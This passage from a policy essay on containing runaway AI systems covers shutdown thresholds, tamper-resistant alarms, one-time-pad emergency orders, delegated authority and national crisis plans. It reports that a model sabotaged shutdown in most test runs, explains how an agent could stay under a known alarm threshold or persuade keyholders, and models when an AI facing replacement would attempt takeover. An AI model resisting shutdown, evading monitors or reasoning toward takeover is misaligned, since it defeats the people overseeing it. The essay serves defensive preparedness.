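| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries | Billions of people could lose food, water or medical care |

As a rule, he would use a class of measures only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures themselves would do. Officials also have to consider how likely it is that the incident is real. If p is that probability, L the damage if nobody acts and C the cost of a measure that would prevent all of it, acting is worthwhile when:

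p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

Suppose a real incident would do 1,000 units of damage. Isolating one data centre does 2 units of damage, so it is worth doing if the chance of a real incident is above 0.2 per cent. Shutting down the national network does 200 units, so the chance should be above 20 per cent.

An alarm may be weaker evidence of a real incident than responders think. Suppose a real incident happens on one day in 1,000, and an alarm detects 99 per cent of real incidents but also goes off on 1 per cent of ordinary days. Over 1,000 days it will give about ten false alarms and one true one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about 9 per cent. That is high enough to justify isolating the data centre but not shutting down the network. If a second, equally accurate alarm with independent causes of error also goes off, the chance rises to about 91 per cent, which justifies shutting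 down the network.

A second alarm adds little if the AI can tamper with both, so at least one should use a source the AI can't reach, such as an electricity meter that staff read by eye. The AI might also set off false alarms to make people distrust the safeguards, just as a saboteur might shake a fence until guards ignore its alarm.

The danger is greatest in Class 2, where a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher would reserve these measures for an imminent loss of human power, and would require very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level. He thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for them, except possibly when people can no longer respond. He also suggests that operators who can't reach anyone in charge may need to shut down by default. This rule would be very risky because a storm or a severed cable can also cut operators off from their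 superiors.

### What each measure depends on

Cutting an AI system's power can still work when the system expects it, because the system needs electricity to run. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that a system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Measures that remove these don't rely on surprise, but they work only if people control the switch and the system isn't already running somewhere else.

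A shutdown command in software is a weaker safeguard than switching off the electricity at the wall, because the AI system may be able to interfere with the command. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models would let a computer shut down in the middle of a task. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage, but some models still interfered.

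Physical measures work best early. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has escaped control but still depends on computers that people can identify. If it starts on ten machines and the number doubles every six hours, responders have to deal with 160 machines after a day and about 41,000 after three days. A measure that would be easy to carry out at the start could therefore be hopeless three days later, whether or not the system expected it.

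Secret thresholds are more fragile. If an alarm goes off when an agent sends more than 1,000 messages an hour, an agent that learns the number can send 999. A hard limit of 1,000 messages works even if the agent knows about it, because the agent can't exceed it. Developers could publish a limit low enough that an agent can do little harm within it, and use secret alarms to look for trouble below that level. The limit should apply to the agents' combined messages, since the agents in the July attack pooled their work.

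The table sorts the main measures by what they depend on and shows how useful each would be if the AI had no hostile aim.

| Measure | Depends on | If the AI expects it | Value in an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power or removing hardware | The AI's physical needs | Still works, unless the system is running elsewhere | High |
| Restricting access and permissions | The AI never having the access | Still works, unless people are persuaded to grant more | High |
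| Circuit breaker with a known trigger | The runaway process reaching the trigger | An adversary may stay below it | High |
| Alarm with an undisclosed threshold | Secrecy | Fails if the system learns the threshold | No better than a published one |
| Random inspection | Nobody knowing what staff will inspect next | Still works if the next choice stays secret | Moderate, though regular checks may do as well |
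| Offline codes for emergency orders | Mathematics and careful custody | Still work, unless the keepers are deceived | Moderate, mainly if normal communications fail |
| Authority delegated in advance | Acting before the system spreads | Still works, but the system may try to deceive the person in charge | High |
| Essential services that can run without AI or networks | Stocks, equipment and trained staff | Still work | High |
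| Deterrence | The AI believing that it would fail | Works only if it does expect it | None |

Most measures that still work when the AI expects them are also useful in an accident. They are therefore a good investment for a government that can't tell whether an accident or an attack is more likely, much like all-hazards protection that costs less than two separate defences. Secret thresholds and deterrence help only against an adversary.

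### Safeguards based on physical and mathematical limits

RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater ask in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* whether engineers could build defences that even a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, could not easily beat. They start from limits that greater intelligence doesn't remove. For example, no system can compute without energy or work out a random number from information that doesn't contain it. They present the idea as a hypothesis and don't promise perfect security. The defences are meant to make an attack take more time and resources, and to make it more likely that people notice it.

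In one thought experiment, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. When AIvan finds stored keys, the defenders move the keys offline. As AIvan's abilities grow, they shield their equipment against stray signals and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. This encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, but a superintelligent system might find a way. The last defence is a one-time pad, which doesn't rely on any such problem.

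A one-time pad combines a message with a random key of the same length. In the simplest case, the message is 1 for "shut down" or 0 for "carry on", and the key is 1 or 0 with equal probability. Alice sends 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. If AIvan intercepts a 1, the message could be "shut down" with a key of 0 or "carry on" with a key of 1. Each message is as likely as it was before he looked, so no amount of computing helps him. Alice and Bob must exchange the key in person, keep it secret and never use it twice. That is too much trouble for ordinary communications, but it is practical for a few pages of emergency orders because the key only has to be as long as the orders.

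Secrecy alone would not stop a forged order. Even if AIvan can't read the message, he could reverse it by changing the 1 to a 0 on its way to Bob. Alice and Bob also need a way to check where an order came from. They could, for instance, share a sealed list with a different random six-digit code for each possible order, and cross off each line after using it. AIvan would then have one chance in a million of guessing the code for a false order.

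An AI may find it easier to persuade the people who hold the codes than to break the mathematics behind them. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND proposal, recalls an experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He played a superintelligent AI in a box, tried to talk another person into letting him out, and often succeeded. In response to this kind of worry, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that persuasion is uncertain and risks exposing the AI. They suggest that sensitive actions should require approval from several people, or a secret divided among them.

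Suppose any three of five keyholders can restart a data centre, and an AI has a 10 per cent chance of persuading each of them. If those chances are independent, the probability that it persuades at least three is below 1 per cent. But if the same argument works on either all of them or none, five keyholders are no safer than one. An AI would probably find it harder to persuade several keyholders at once if they had different employers and sources of information.

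Requiring several approvals makes sense for restarting a system but could be disastrous for stopping one. Gruetzemacher proposes that power stations keep a physical emergency shutdown under human control, and that two people confirm a restart in person. He also proposes that robots stop unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from equipment that people control. An AI that blocked communications would then disable the robots, whereas if they ran until ordered to stop, it might block the order. The drawback is that an ordinary network failure would stop them too.

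These physical limits protect only systems that engineers have designed around them, and most computers and power stations weren't built that way. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came nowhere near these limits. Gruetzemacher thinks governments can start upgrading systems at once, but he warns against planning only for human attackers. Designing around physical limits is probably most useful for a few critical controls, such as emergency orders and power switches, where one person can check that the protection works.

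### Who can give the order?

A safeguard that works in principle may come too late if nobody already has the authority to use it. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the single agent that reached the internet in September 2026. A government that had to call ministers together, establish the facts and find a legal power to act would probably take much longer.

Delegating authority in advance can save that time. For example, a shift manager might be allowed to disconnect one data centre, a national official to disconnect all those run by one company, and a minister to restrict the wider network. Actions that would do less harm if mistaken should require less evidence and a lower rank. A rule that the order expires after six hours unless a more senior official renews it would limit the damage from a false alarm. Against an adversary, however, the restriction should stay in place until the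 senior official explicitly decides to lift it, so that it doesn't lapse if nobody answers the telephone.

It does little harm for an AI to know who holds emergency powers, provided that it can't impersonate those people. It might still try to mislead them or flood them with messages, so each office-holder needs a deputy in another place and a way to confirm orders without using the affected network. The public also needs a way to check whether official messages are real. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* raises the question of who would speak to people when false messages are flooding their feeds. A government could announce beforehand which office will speak and on which radio frequency.

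### Surviving the cure

A minister who believes that a network shutdown will leave hospitals without medicine may hesitate until it is too late. Gruetzemacher therefore counts preparation for the side effects of containment as a safety measure in itself. In the earlier example, a network shutdown cost 200 units and was worthwhile only if the chance of a real incident exceeded 20 per cent. If hospitals, shops and water companies could cope well enough to cut the cost to 50, the threshold would fall to 5 per cent, and a single alarm would justify a shutdown. There would still be about ten needless shutdowns for each necessary one, so officials should check further if they have time.

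He puts food and electricity first, followed by medical supplies. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he says no state has acted on their findings. Other preparations are more familiar, such as training staff at the riverside water plant to run its pumps by hand for a week. The government can then disconnect the plant's computers without cutting off the city's water. The same training helps after a flood or an ordinary cyberattack.

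A stock of medicine is harder for an AI to get around than the defences that terrorist groups have evaded, because it is useful whatever the AI does. Jackson, who led RAND's earlier study of how those groups got around defences, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that resilience and risk management should be core elements of a competitive national AI strategy.

### Would resilience deter an AI?

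Gruetzemacher hopes that resilience would deter an AI from attempting a takeover, but this depends on a credible threat of containment. Governments may not carry out a threat to shut down networks if a shutdown would ruin their own countries. If people could live through one, the threat would be more credible, and an AI planning a takeover would be less sure of success.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continuing to work under human control at 20. Attempting a takeover is its better option only if the chance of success is above 20 per cent. If better defences cut that chance from 30 to 10 per cent, the system should keep working under human control.

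Now suppose the system expects its developers to replace it next month, so that continuing to work is worth only 2. It would gain from any attempt with more than a 2 per cent chance of success, and the better defences would no longer deter it. Gruetzemacher raises this objection himself. A system that is growing more capable would normally have a reason to wait, but the prospect of replacement removes that reason.

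An early attempt isn't necessarily bad for people, because a system that acts in haste may be weaker and less entrenched. The defences still help in this example, since the attempt now fails nine times out of ten instead of seven. But announcing defences too soon could also prompt a system to act before they are ready. If it learns that its chance of success will fall from 30 to 10 per cent next year, it has a reason to act this year. Governments might do better to publicise defences once they are in place than to publish a timetable for building them.

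This argument assumes that the system compares its prospects in roughly this way and cares what happens to it. The behaviour of the agents in the July attack gives some reason to doubt that. If deterrence works, it is an extra benefit of resilience, but it is a poor reason to choose a measure that would otherwise do little.

### How far have governments got?

China has gone further than other countries in writing plans for AI emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, and divide the response into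 prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery.

China already used these four phases for natural disasters and epidemics. Using them for AI too has the usual advantages of all-hazards planning, but they don't specify what responders should do if the AI reacts. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. They want developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures that take effect once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, and compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

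The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (February 2026) described China as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 would handle AI incidents within the existing crisis framework, where the closest category is a cyber incident. The article objects that this category covers breaches of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems. A model that copies itself and resists its operators may not have breached anyone's system, so the wrong officials might end up in charge with the wrong instructions.

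It calls for a separate plan that brings in AI companies and data centre operators, most of whom have no experience of Australian emergency management. The plan would set out options, such as restricting access to a model or isolating the affected systems, and who can authorise each one. Many of the models and computers would be abroad, so Australia would also need working contacts with other governments, especially the American one.

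The United States has had a National Cyber Incident Response Plan since 2016 and published a draft update in December 2024. The draft rates incidents on a scale from "white", for an insignificant incident, to "black", for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives (Matthews, *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*). The Australian objection to cyber plans would apply here too. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes the federal AI Action Plan as a high-level blueprint that leaves open questions about who has the authority to act.

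California and Congress produced three proposals in November 2026 that would allow emergency shutdowns of AI. None was law by 23 November, and Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that they leave the triggers undefined. The objection is reasonable, because companies and courts need to know when the government may act. But a law could define the kind of danger that justifies a shutdown and still keep the exact alarm settings confidential.

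Reporting rules are further along. California requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI allows two days for an incident that causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. These deadlines help governments organise a response, but they are far too long for the reports to trigger a circuit breaker. Containment will depend on the developer for at least the first hours. Curi reported that AI companies are rehearsing for a catastrophe, but mainly for its political aftermath.

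Britain announced new protections against increasingly powerful AI in October 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Even if countries agreed on that principle, they would still have to decide who disconnects what when a system is running in several of them at once.

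Chatham House suggests that international organisations could prepare protocols that they can activate without waiting for states to agree. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, already has crisis arrangements that it could extend to shocks caused by AI. Activating such protocols would be quicker than negotiating a treaty during an emergency. But an organisation can use only the powers it has, and disconnecting a data centre will usually require action by the host country's government.
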